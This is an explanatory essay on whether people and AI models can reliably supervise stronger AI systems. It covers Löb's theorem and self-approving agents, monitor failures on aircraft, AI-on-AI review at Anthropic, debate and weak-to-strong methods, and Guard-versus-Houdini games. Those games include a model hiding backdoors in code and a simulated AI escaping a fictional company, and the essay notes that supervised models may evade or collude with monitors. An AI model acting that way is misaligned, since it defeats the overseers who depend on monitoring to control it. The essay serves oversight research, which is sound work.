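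The person running the test still has to trust the computers, the program that compares the results and how they obtained the files. An attack through the processor is harder if the test uses different makes of computer. Somebody also has to read the source code, because the test shows only that it matches the machine code and would not detect a secret password written into the source.

A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone has attacked the compiler either. Wheeler found that organisations often couldn't reproduce their own compilers with the original tools, because they hadn't recorded everything that affected the result.

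### Why a logical system can't vouch for itself

A kernel may apply its rules correctly and still accept a false result if the rules are faulty. A logical system is *inconsistent* if it can prove both a statement and its opposite. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a dangerous action is safe.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem. It applies to systems whose proofs a machine can check and that contain enough arithmetic to describe their own proofs. If such a system is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can also prove that it is consistent.

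Martin Löb proved a related theorem in 1955. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that if a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X. The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then X is true".

1. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. Together with L, this gives X. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if L is provable, then X is provable".
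2. Suppose the system can also prove "if X is provable, then X is true". Joining the two statements gives "if L is provable, then X is true", which is L. The system has now proved L.
3. Since it has proved L, it can prove that L is provable, and L then gives X.

None of these steps requires X to be true, so X could be "1 = 2". A system that endorsed all its own proofs would endorse any proof of "1 = 2", and by Löb's theorem it could then prove that 1 = 2. A consistent system can therefore endorse its proofs of a statement only if it can already prove that statement. Gödel's theorem follows, because "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2" amounts to the claim that the system can't prove 1 = 2, which means it is consistent.

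A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound, meaning that everything the weaker one proves is true. A logician can turn a system S₀ into a stronger system S₁ by adding the soundness of S₀ as an axiom. S₁ can't prove its own soundness, but S₂, built from S₁ in the same way, can prove that S₁ is sound, and so on without end.

This tower is a regress of supervisors, each of which assumes everything the one below it assumes and something more. Someone who doubts S₀ has at least as much reason to doubt S₁, so moving up the tower doesn't remove the doubt. Most people who trust ordinary arithmetic do so because its axioms seem obviously true and nobody has found a contradiction in them.

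### Machines that approve their successors

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered a machine that aims to build a more capable successor and acts only if it can prove that its action meets some standard, such as safety. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent "tiles" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

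The first machine can't check all its successor's actions beforehand, because a more capable successor may find actions that the first machine can't predict. It has to approve the successor's way of deciding instead. It might reason that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will act only after proving them safe. But if both machines use the same logical system, this reasoning requires the first machine to accept that whatever the system proves safe is safe, which Löb's theorem prevents.

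A machine can approve a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. A machine that uses S₅ could build one that uses S₄, which could build one that uses S₃. After five generations the machines would use S₀, although each was supposed to be better than the last.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways around part of this problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that they described two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent could justify activating the next, and none fell below a chosen level of logical strength. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (2014), Soares showed that some proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can first prove certain convenient facts about their environment. In other environments, someone would still have to establish those facts.

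Another possibility is to give up certainty. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. Suppose a reasoner using this method now considers a statement unlikely. It will still assign the statement a probability of at least about 95 per cent on the condition that it later becomes more than 95 per cent confident in it. In this sense it relies on its future reasoning, except for some paradoxical statements about its own future beliefs. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, so an owner can't use it to determine whether the reasoner will be reliable by a particular date.

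*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches similar results for agents that choose whatever they expect to work out best. Under certain conditions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The paper describes these results as preliminary, and says that one of them relies on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Even an agent that keeps its goals isn't necessarily safe, because those goals may be bad.

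*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects more broadly to agents that rely on proofs. It argues that successful AI had already moved from logic to statistical learning, and that a proof about the outside world depends on assumptions about how likely different worlds are. If those assumptions are arbitrary, the proof is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. This objection weakens the case for making a machine prove that it will succeed in the world, but it matters less for a proof that a program can't write to a certain file.

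### What people can still prove and test

Löb's theorem doesn't stop anyone from checking a particular machine. An interlock with ten switches, each on or off, has 1,024 possible settings. An engineer who tests one setting per second can try them all in about 17 minutes, without needing the interlock to prove anything about itself.

People can also prove limited facts about larger programs. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and many other questions about programs have the same problem. But a kernel doesn't have to decide for every program, because it can reject any that come without a proof.

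Even consistency is sometimes easy to establish from outside. Wheeler wrote three formal proofs about his compiler test, but first he had to make sure that the assumptions behind each one didn't contradict each other. For each set, a program found an imaginary world of only two objects in which all the assumptions were true, which would be impossible if they contradicted each other. This works because Wheeler didn't try to prove the assumptions consistent using only the assumptions themselves.

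The owner of a machine that modifies itself can use this by keeping the kernel outside the parts the machine may rewrite. *Paradoxes of rational agency* mentions such a restriction. Each new version of the machine then has to send its proofs to the same kernel, which never has to approve a replacement for itself. However, the machine can't improve the kernel, and every action has to wait for a proof. People also still have to trust the kernel's rules, for the same sorts of reasons they trust arithmetic.

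### Whether the rule is the right one

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a monitor had triggered an automatic reset because its data showed the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees a second. The monitor's designers had considered that rate implausible and treated it as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

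The monitor had done what its designers specified, so proving that its software matched the specification would not have prevented the displays from going blank.

A rule can also leave out the case that matters. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate monitor could warn of low fuel, but another computer ignored its warnings unless both fuel-control computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

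Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor should have checked whether the fuel was properly distributed between the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier. They recommend taking a monitor's rules from the argument that the whole aircraft is safe. A rule taken from the instructions for one component may repeat the mistake the monitor is supposed to catch.

A badly chosen rule can matter more than a fault in the monitor. If the main system fails once in 1,000 uses, the monitor's rule doesn't cover one in ten of those failures, and the monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, then up to about one use in 9,200 ends in an uncaught failure. Proving beyond doubt that the monitor is perfect would improve this only to one in 10,000, while extending the rule to cover every failure would improve it to one in 100,000.

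Engineers can check a specification by looking for contradictions, working out its consequences, and trying it on records of past accidents. They can also prove that it follows from a more general specification, but then they need to know whether that one is right. This regress ends when people decide that a specification describes what they want, and they can be wrong about that.

For some tasks, nobody has managed to write a specification. A bank might want to stop its AI agents from misleading customers, but a sentence can be true and still mislead a customer who doesn't know what it leaves out. Checking for that takes judgement, and a supervisor that can judge thousands of messages a minute is likely to be another AI model, too large for people to read line by line.

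## How reliably do AI models supervise other AI models?

AI developers already use models to check other models, mainly because their agents produce more than people can read. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the agents that employees directed in August 2026 ran for six times as many hours as the employees worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). In the company's research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

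Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that these ratios assume a 40-hour week for employees and add up the running time of every agent, so six agents running side by side for an hour count as six hours. The ratios therefore don't mean that agents do six or 19 times as much useful work.

In some jobs, AI agents write more than one person could read. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the time an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. It is 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Each engineer would need more than ten full-time assistants to read it all.

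Anthropic uses the term "meta-work" for directing agents and keeping track of them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that meta-work rose from 10 to 22 per cent of Anthropic employees' interactive sessions with Claude. Hochstein gives 29 per cent for infrastructure teams, the highest of any group. Meta-work includes having one agent review another's output, but also writing instructions for agents and assessing their performance, so the figures don't show how much checking the models do themselves.

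People are still involved in much of this work. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80 per cent of the time waiting for someone to respond, which gives the company a strong reason to let another model respond instead. One engineer complained that agents can't tell which of their requests are urgent, and compared them to a group of children in which one wants a juice box opened as urgently as another wants help with a bleeding finger. Some employees have tried using an agent to sort the requests. If that agent ranks an urgent request too low, the engineer may not see it in time.

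Outside investigators have the same difficulty. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, helped examine the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, he said the volume of data made it impossible to work out what had happened without AI.

Some monitors also act while an agent is working. Watcher, which Apollo Research launched in February 2026, checks each action a coding agent proposes, such as deleting a file. A fast filter passes anything suspicious to a more specialised program, which can block the action or ask a person to confirm it. This saves time and reduces false alarms, but the specialised program never checks actions the filter fails to flag. If the filter catches 95 per cent of harmful actions and the specialised program recognises 90 per cent of those, the two together stop only 85.5 per cent.

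### Early methods for judging stronger models

A filter may need to recognise only a few obvious dangers. It is harder to judge work that the judge could not do. Researchers call methods for this *scalable oversight*, because they are meant to let weaker supervisors, human or machine, judge the work of stronger AI systems.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed one such method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Suppose one model claims that a 1,000-page contract contains no penalty clause. The judge can't read the whole contract, but the other model can point to a penalty clause on page 612, and the judge can read that page. The researchers hoped that false claims would be harder to defend than to expose.

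"AI Safety via Debate" tested whether a debate between two AI systems could help a weaker one judge correctly, using pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose them, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

Debate is less promising if the mistake is hard to find. A dishonest debater can present a long argument in which every step looks plausible, and the honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) mentions theoretical work by Brown-Cohen and others on the conditions under which debate still works against such arguments. Designers can learn from those results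 what a debate needs, but not whether a particular model's arguments meet the conditions.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed another method, which builds up supervision in stages by using reward models recursively. A *reward model* learns from people's judgements to predict which outputs they would prefer, and developers use its scores to train other models. People who couldn't easily judge a long novel, for example, might use assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. Developers would train those assistants on easier judgements, then use the people's assisted judgements to train the model that writes novels. People stay involved at each stage, but a mistake in how the assistants summarise plots can influence every judgement made with their help.

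Burns, Izmailov and colleagues asked in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) whether a strong model trained by a weak one would simply copy its mistakes. They had a weak model answer questions, then trained a strong model on those answers. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the training closed:

*share of gap closed = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (best score − supervisor's score),*

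where the best score is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the best possible student 90, the training has closed half the gap.

The students usually did better than their supervisors. GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks with a supervisor only about as capable as GPT-2, after an adjustment that favored GPT-4's own answers when they differed from the supervisor's. It recovered much less of its full performance when it had to predict which answers people would prefer. These results suggest that a weak supervisor can draw out some of a strong model's existing abilities. But the researchers could check the students' answers against an answer key, which a supervisor of more capable models may not have.

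### Guards and Houdinis

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a supervisor's chances depend on the gap in ability. They had models play games in which a *Guard* tries to stop a *Houdini*, usually a more capable model, from escaping or deceiving it. They rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, then

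*chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400)).*

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. If the Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, the Guard wins one game in 11.

Each model has one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, because a model may be better at catching deception than at practising it. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with a rating for general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

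They expected general ability to matter only within a certain range, and tested this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent can then get only as far as 20. The same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 winning totals. The least capable models wrote programs that played the game badly, more capable models wrote better ones, and further ability made no difference once a model had found the winning strategy.

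The four games about oversight were more complicated:

- In *Mafia*, five villagers try to identify one player who is secretly eliminating them. The villagers are Guards and the secret player is the Houdini. More capable models were better in both roles, but improved faster as villagers.
- In *Debate*, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge acts as the Guard. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not become harder to judge. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a fourth, more capable judges did hardly any better.
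- In *Backdoor Code*, the Houdini hides a fault in a program. The program must still pass its normal tests, and the Guard must fail to notice anything suspicious. More capable models won more often as Houdinis, but gained little as Guards.
- In *Wargames*, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays the company's monitor. A third model decides what happens over five simulated months. More capable monitors did better, while more capable escapers did about as well as less capable ones.

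In Backdoor Code, the better Houdinis won more often because more of their programs worked. Among programs that worked and contained a fault, those written by more capable models were no more likely to get past the Guard. A supervisor's job might therefore get harder mainly because its opponent has become more competent, even if the opponent is no better at deception.

### When a chain of supervisors helps

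A weak model might do better against a strong one with the help of models of intermediate strength. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted supervisor of the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues calculated the chance that the whole chain succeeds by multiplying the chances for each step:

*chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ.*

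Every step in this chain has to succeed, so an extra step helps only if it makes the others much easier.

Suppose the strongest model is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's skill in both roles. Suppose also that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. If the first Guard supervises the strongest model directly, it is 400 points behind (800 minus 400) and has a 9 per cent chance of winning.

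With four steps, each Guard faces a Houdini only 200 points above it in general ability. The game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage, so the Guard wins 76 per cent of the time. The chance that the Guards win all four games is 33 per cent.

| Number of steps | Guards have a 400-point advantage | Neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
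| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Eight steps do worse than four even when the game favours Guards, because the last few steps make each game only slightly easier and add more chances to lose. When the game favours neither side, a Guard is always at a disadvantage against a more able Houdini, so it will probably lose each game that an extra step adds.

More steps therefore help if Guards have a large enough advantage over Houdinis of equal ability, and the best number of steps then rises with the gap in general ability. In games that very strongly favour Guards, the best number approaches one step for about every 174 points of that gap. If the game favours Houdinis, the calculations suggest that a single step is best, although its chance of success may be very small.

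Real games needn't favour the same side at every level of general ability. In Backdoor Code, Guards have the advantage when both players have little general ability, but Houdinis gain more from each increase in that ability and eventually overtake them. Two steps are best for a range of gaps, and one step is best again for larger gaps.

Engels and colleagues then estimated the best chain's chance of success when the gap in general ability is 400 points:

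| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate who guesses at random is right half the time, while a Guard that acts at random in the other games almost never wins. Debate's much higher success estimate is therefore only weak evidence about whether the judge can follow the argument. In every game, the estimates generally fall as the gap widens, with Debate levelling off at about 50 per cent.

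### Which results are measurements

Engels and colleagues measured the results of individual games by having many pairs of models play each other, including 50 Wargames for each pair, and recording which model won.

Engels and colleagues predicted the success rates for chains by fitting straight lines to the models' ratings and assuming that the lines continue. In Backdoor Code, for instance, even the strongest Houdinis won no more than about half their games against the weakest Guards. The estimate that the best chain would succeed only 10 per cent of the time must therefore come from extending the lines to larger differences than the models showed. This extension may be unreliable, because improvement in the counting game stopped once models had mastered it.

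The calculation also treats the steps as independent. Dependence between several supervisors of one action usually makes them less effective, but it could help a chain. Four independent games, each with a 76 per cent chance of success, give a 33 per cent chance of winning all four. If the Guards all won or all lost for the same reason, the chance would stay at 76 per cent. Dependence could also do harm, for example if an early Guard approved a model with a hidden fault and that model passed the fault on to its successor. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that connections between steps could make errors grow or shrink, but they tested only single steps.

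A more basic assumption is that a supervised model becomes trustworthy when the Guard wins. Identifying the secret player in Mafia, for example, doesn't make that player honest. In practice, developers would have to use what the supervisor found to retrain the model and then check whether the retraining worked, and the games include neither step.

The games were simple. The hidden faults only had to get past automated tests, and people could often spot them easily. The models deceived one another because the researchers had told them to. In Wargames, a model with its own tendencies decided whether the AI system had escaped. That model or the players introduced the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, in 12 per cent of the stories as the person the AI was trying to manipulate.

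The 9.4 per cent estimate is therefore not a forecast for any real system. The evidence better supports the finding that, as models improve, the advantage can shift to either the supervisor or the model it supervises, depending on the task. So a developer choosing a method of supervision can look for tasks in which extra ability helps the supervisor more.

Even a fairly reliable chain of supervision might not be reliable enough if developers had to use it repeatedly. Suppose they run one for every new generation of models, and each run has a 10 per cent chance of an irreversible failure. The chance of avoiding such a failure for seven generations is only 48 per cent. Engels and colleagues compare AI with nuclear reactors, for which American regulators require less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation.

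### Models that make the same mistakes

At Anthropic, one agent can review another's work, and the two may be copies of the same model. The reviewer is then as capable as the agent it checks, but it may also make the same mistakes, which is a common-cause failure.

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using the answers of more than 350 models. On one public set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question had three wrong options and each model picked one at random, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to make similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models did so even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

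This matters for a supervisor that answers the question itself and compares the results. When both models are wrong, the comparison raises an alarm only if their answers differ, so at the 60 per cent rate of agreement it would miss six in ten of those questions.

Similarity between models is hard to measure because accurate models agree mainly by being right. Two models that each answer 95 per cent of questions correctly must agree on at least 90 per cent of them, even if they never make the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone.

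"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" reports that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. A judge with this bias may miss an error because the answer resembles one it would have given. The paper also reports that weak-to-strong training worked better when the supervisor and the student knew different things, since the student can then combine what the supervisor teaches it with knowledge the supervisor lacks.

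Most worryingly for supervision, the models' mistakes became more similar as their abilities increased. Suppose a reviewing model catches 90 per cent of an agent's careless slips, but only 10 per cent of its misunderstandings, because it usually misunderstands the same things. If 80 per cent of the agent's mistakes are slips, the reviewer catches 74 per cent of all mistakes. If better training removes most of the slips, so that they make up only 20 per cent of the remaining mistakes, the reviewer catches 26 per cent. The reviewer then adds less to the agent's reliability, even though the agent may be much more reliable than before.

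These studies tested older models than developers now use, mostly on questions with known answers. They show that models share too many mistakes for developers to assume their errors are independent, but they don't show how often a current model would miss a harmful action by a current agent. Developers could measure this by planting mistakes for the supervising model to find, but they would have to include misunderstandings as well as slips.

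Using a supervisor model from another company may help somewhat, though less than one might expect, and using different kinds of evidence may help more. The company Goodfire, according to Inc. Russia, uses small programs to look for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity, which may be harder for the model to fake than its outward behaviour. The programmer Simon Willison prefers detailed records of network activity and conventional tools for analysing them. A network record can show that an agent contacted a forbidden server even if every supervising model accepts the agent's explanation. Such evidence is also useful because a supervised model may try to evade its monitor or collude with it.

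### People who judge with a model's help

When models disagree, a person may have to decide between them, and the models can help with that decision. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. These people did much better than either the assistant alone or people without it. The result was encouraging because it suggested that people could use a model's knowledge while correcting its mistakes.

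Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the assistant's when they didn't. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never recognises a bad argument. But it depends on the person knowing things the model doesn't, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

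Recchia and colleagues tested people without that advantage. They gave 192 participants questions with two possible answers, in subjects where the participants were unlikely to be experts. The assistant, a version of GPT-4, answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it, and the other half went straight to the chat.

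The extra arguments were meant to counter *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A judge who expects the model to be right may look for reasons to agree with it. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. It may also have persuaded some people to reject correct answers.

A supervisor's overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well it supervises. A person who always accepts this model's answers is right 75 per cent of the time but never catches a mistake. Suppose a more critical person overturns 40 per cent of the model's wrong answers, but also 15 per cent of its right ones. That person is right about 74 per cent of the time. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time, the critical person would be right only about 83 per cent of the time, and accepting everything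 would look far better. Yet the critical person would still catch 40 per cent of the mistakes, which may be worth the false alarms if a missed mistake could do great harm.

Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better at the task than the AI system, but when the AI system was better, people tended to make its results worse. People supervising highly capable models would usually be working with a system that is better at the task than they are.

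Persuasive models are harder to supervise. In an experiment by Khan and others, researchers assigned a single model an answer to argue for, whether or not the answer was correct. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, so they became less accurate as the models improved. This is a reason to prefer debate, in which an equally strong opponent can challenge the model's argument, but the opponent helps only if it notices the mistake.

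In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave participants long answers written by GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. After checking, participants became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. One group also received step-by-step guidance on how to check the claims, but it gave them no overall advantage, perhaps partly because the guidance came from the same model that had written the answers.

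## Is the person at the top of the hierarchy still in control?

People who check a model's answer with that model's guidance are in a position much like one Stanisław Lem described in 1964. In "Doubts and Antinomies", part of *Summa Technologiae*, he asked how people could supervise the machines that run an economy if they needed other machines to understand the results.

### Lem's coordinators

Lem expected machines to take over the production and distribution of goods. The local machines would come into conflict over investment, research and energy, so countries or continents would need higher machines to coordinate them, and eventually there might be one for the whole planet. A board of people would check the machines' decisions, but each decision would involve far more factors than people could track, so the board would use its own machines to repeat the work.

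Those machines might well reach different answers. An economy has too many variables for an exact solution, so each machine has to approximate, and each may weigh conflicting needs differently. Lem compared them to people who take turns playing chess against the same opponent and don't all make the same moves.

The board could add another machine to settle the disagreement, but it would have no better way to check that one. Lem wrote that an infinite regress is impossible. He argued that there is no point in building coordinators unless they can handle more variables than a person can, but then a person can't judge their results unaided. A controller who accepts whatever the checking machine reports is merely "transporting the information tape from place to place". If two machines disagree, he can only toss a coin. Lem concluded that such a person isn't in control and "only thinks he is".

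When discussing machines that write scientific theories, Lem also considered "antagonistic" machines that would control one another. If their results contradict each other, people who can't follow either theory have no way to choose between them. Speed is part of the difficulty, since a bacterium would divide hundreds of times while a person read through its genetic code once. A machine could shorten its theory for human readers by leaving out part of the content, but Lem feared that even the short version would be too complicated.

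A government might ban any coordinating machine whose results people can't assess. Lem called this "pure fiction". He thought that as an economy grew more complicated, it would need more regulation than people could provide, and they would then have to break the ban. Vinge objected to bans because he thought somebody else would get the advantage first. Lem's objection would apply even if a single government ruled the world. But it holds only if people will never accept a simpler or less efficient economy to keep control of it. They already accept some inefficiency for safety, for example when an exchange halts trading.

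### The board above the steel mill

Lem had criticised an earlier attempt to keep people at the top. The British cyberneticist Stafford Beer designed an automatic steel mill with a "brain" that would respond to changes in the supply of coal, ore and workers and the demand for steel, much as an animal's body adjusts to stay alive. Some experts complained that the design lacked "religion". An animal may survive by eating other animals, which raised the question of whether the mill had the right to ruin its competitors. It was also unclear whether the mill should turn itself into a plastics factory if the world stopped needing steel.

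Beer replied that a board of owners would make the most general decisions, and the brain would only carry them out in the best way. Lem thought this only seemed to remove the moral questions from the machine, because carrying out a general decision can mean laying off workers or cutting their pay. If the brain has to consult a manager each time, the mill no longer regulates itself, but if the brain acts alone, it may harm people in ways nobody foresaw. It might even damage the country's economy by running the mill so well that every competitor goes bankrupt.

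The owners can't rely on the machine to warn them, because it doesn't detect when it is doing harm or to whom. Rules don't fully solve this. Lem expected that a mill bound by labour law would treat its own workers better but might treat rival companies worse.

There is a middle ground between Lem's two options, consulting a manager every time and never consulting one. If the brain makes 10,000 decisions a day and five of them affect people's jobs, the owners can reserve those five for themselves and leave it the rest, such as coal orders. Companies divide work between boards and managers in a similar way. But the owners have to describe the reserved decisions beforehand. If they reserve only dismissals, the brain may save the same money by shortening everyone's shifts without consulting them.

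### Checking a plan without making one

The first half of Lem's dilemma overlooks speed. A machine that considers the same ten factors as a person, but in a millisecond, is well worth building, and a person can later review a sample of its decisions.

The second half assumes that people can judge an answer only if they can work it out themselves. Proof checking and some economic plans are exceptions. Suppose a mill earns £300 for each beam it makes and £200 for each rail. A beam needs two hours in the furnace and one hour of rolling, while a rail needs one hour of each. The mill has 100 hours of furnace time and 80 hours of rolling time.

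A machine recommends making 20 beams and 60 rails, which would earn £18,000. The owners can easily confirm that this plan uses exactly the time available. The machine can also show them that no plan earns more, by pricing every hour of furnace or rolling time at £100:

1. A beam uses three hours in total, worth £300, and a rail uses two hours, worth £200. Each product therefore earns exactly as much as the time it uses.
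2. The mill has 180 hours in total, worth £18,000.
3. No combination of beams and rails can use more time than the mill has, so none can earn more than £18,000.

Mathematicians call this method linear programming duality. The owners don't have to know how the machine found the plan or the price. With a million products, they would need a program to do the checking, but it would be simple enough for people to examine.

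A short proof like this settles some disagreements between machines without a coin toss. If a second machine offers a plan that earns £17,000, the first plan is better. However, many planning problems have no known proof this short. The proof also holds only if the figures for earnings and hours are right, and it can't show whether the mill should maximise its earnings.

Lem's machines might disagree only about how to weigh a plan's consequences. Suppose they agree that one plan for a power station would create 2,000 jobs and add £10 to every household's bill, while another would create 500 jobs and leave bills unchanged. If they differ only in how they weigh jobs against bills, people can decide which outcome they prefer without repeating any calculations.

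Deciding is harder if the machines disagree about what will happen, for instance if one predicts that a plan will create 2,000 jobs and the other predicts 500. People can compare the machines' past forecasts, try the plan in one region or choose whichever option is easier to reverse. If the situation is new, the choice is irreversible and the answer is due today, they can't do any of these things, and Lem's coin toss fairly describes the choice they have left.

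### Passengers, shareholders and rulers

A taxi passenger can control where the taxi goes without knowing the route because she chooses the destination and can recognise it when she arrives. The people in Lem's story about the tooth medicine asked for a high standard of living, and for many years they would have seen nothing wrong. Lem pointed out that a society's goals change, so a machine that served the original goals well might later work against the new ones.

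Shareholders who couldn't run a company can still dismiss its chief executive for poor results. But they have to learn about the results from someone the executive doesn't control, act before the company fails, and find a replacement. When a machine is in charge, its replacement may repeat its mistakes if every available machine learned from similar data. A country that could no longer distribute food without its coordinating machine might be unable to dismiss it.

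Rulers have always depended on experts whose work they couldn't check. A president can't redo an epidemiologist's calculations, but she can question the epidemiologist and consult a rival. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain why delegating to an AI agent is only partly comparable to delegating to a person. A manager who delegates work relies on the employee having learned the organisation's priorities through training and experience. The manager can ask whether the employee understands why something matters, and correct a misunderstanding in conversation. An AI agent hasn't learned those priorities in the same way, and a conversation may not change how it behaves afterwards.

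Economists who study delegation assume that the worker has their own interests, which the employer can influence with pay or penalties. Baum and colleagues replace this assumption for AI agents. In their account, an agent may depart from its owner's wishes because of tendencies it acquired in development, so a bonus wouldn't help.

The comparison with rulers is also weaker than it seems, because some rulers do lose control to their experts. Lem imagined machines that only give advice and leave every final decision to people. Whenever people rejected the advice, they would find they had done worse. After several painful lessons, humanity might become "a well-behaved child" that always does as it is told. Someone who always accepts good advice may still be in control, if the advice would change when her wishes changed and she would reject it if it became bad. But an observer can't tell whether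 both conditions hold from a record in which she accepted everything.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that people should keep such control but nobody had defined it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* and argued that a person's presence in the loop isn't enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on takes part in the process but has too little information to control it.

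They based their account on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. According to that theory, people control their actions if they act through a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this to machines and set two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
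- *Tracing*: people can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. *Many roads lead to Rome*, a study of doctors' attitudes to decision-support software, quotes their requirement that this person have "a proper moral understanding".

Baum and colleagues say that a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently if the reason were different. Engineers usually study how a controller causes changes in a machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* points out that tracking is more abstract, because it concerns whether the machine's behaviour varies with people's reasons and goals. A system could therefore track people's reasons while acting too fast for anyone to intervene.

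Some reasons concern the next action, and others a whole plan. Baum and colleagues describe an example by the philosopher Giulio Mecacci, in which a self-driving car brakes and merges correctly in response to traffic but ignores the driver's wish that the journey as a whole be safe rather than quick.

### A payment system with several supervisors

Judging a bank's control over its payments by the two conditions leads to different conclusions from asking whether someone can press a stop button. Suppose the bank's payment program completes each transfer in 20 milliseconds. A limiting device enforces fixed rules, and an AI model looks for fraud. Every night, a second model reviews the first one's decisions and adjusts it. The head of payments is responsible for all of this but can't stop an individual transfer in time.

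The bank learns that criminals are persuading elderly customers to send their savings to newly opened accounts. The head of payments adds a rule that holds any such transfer above £1,000 for a day. She sends 100 test transfers of this kind before and after the change. The system holds none before and all 100 after, so it responds to her decision even though she doesn't handle any individual transfer.

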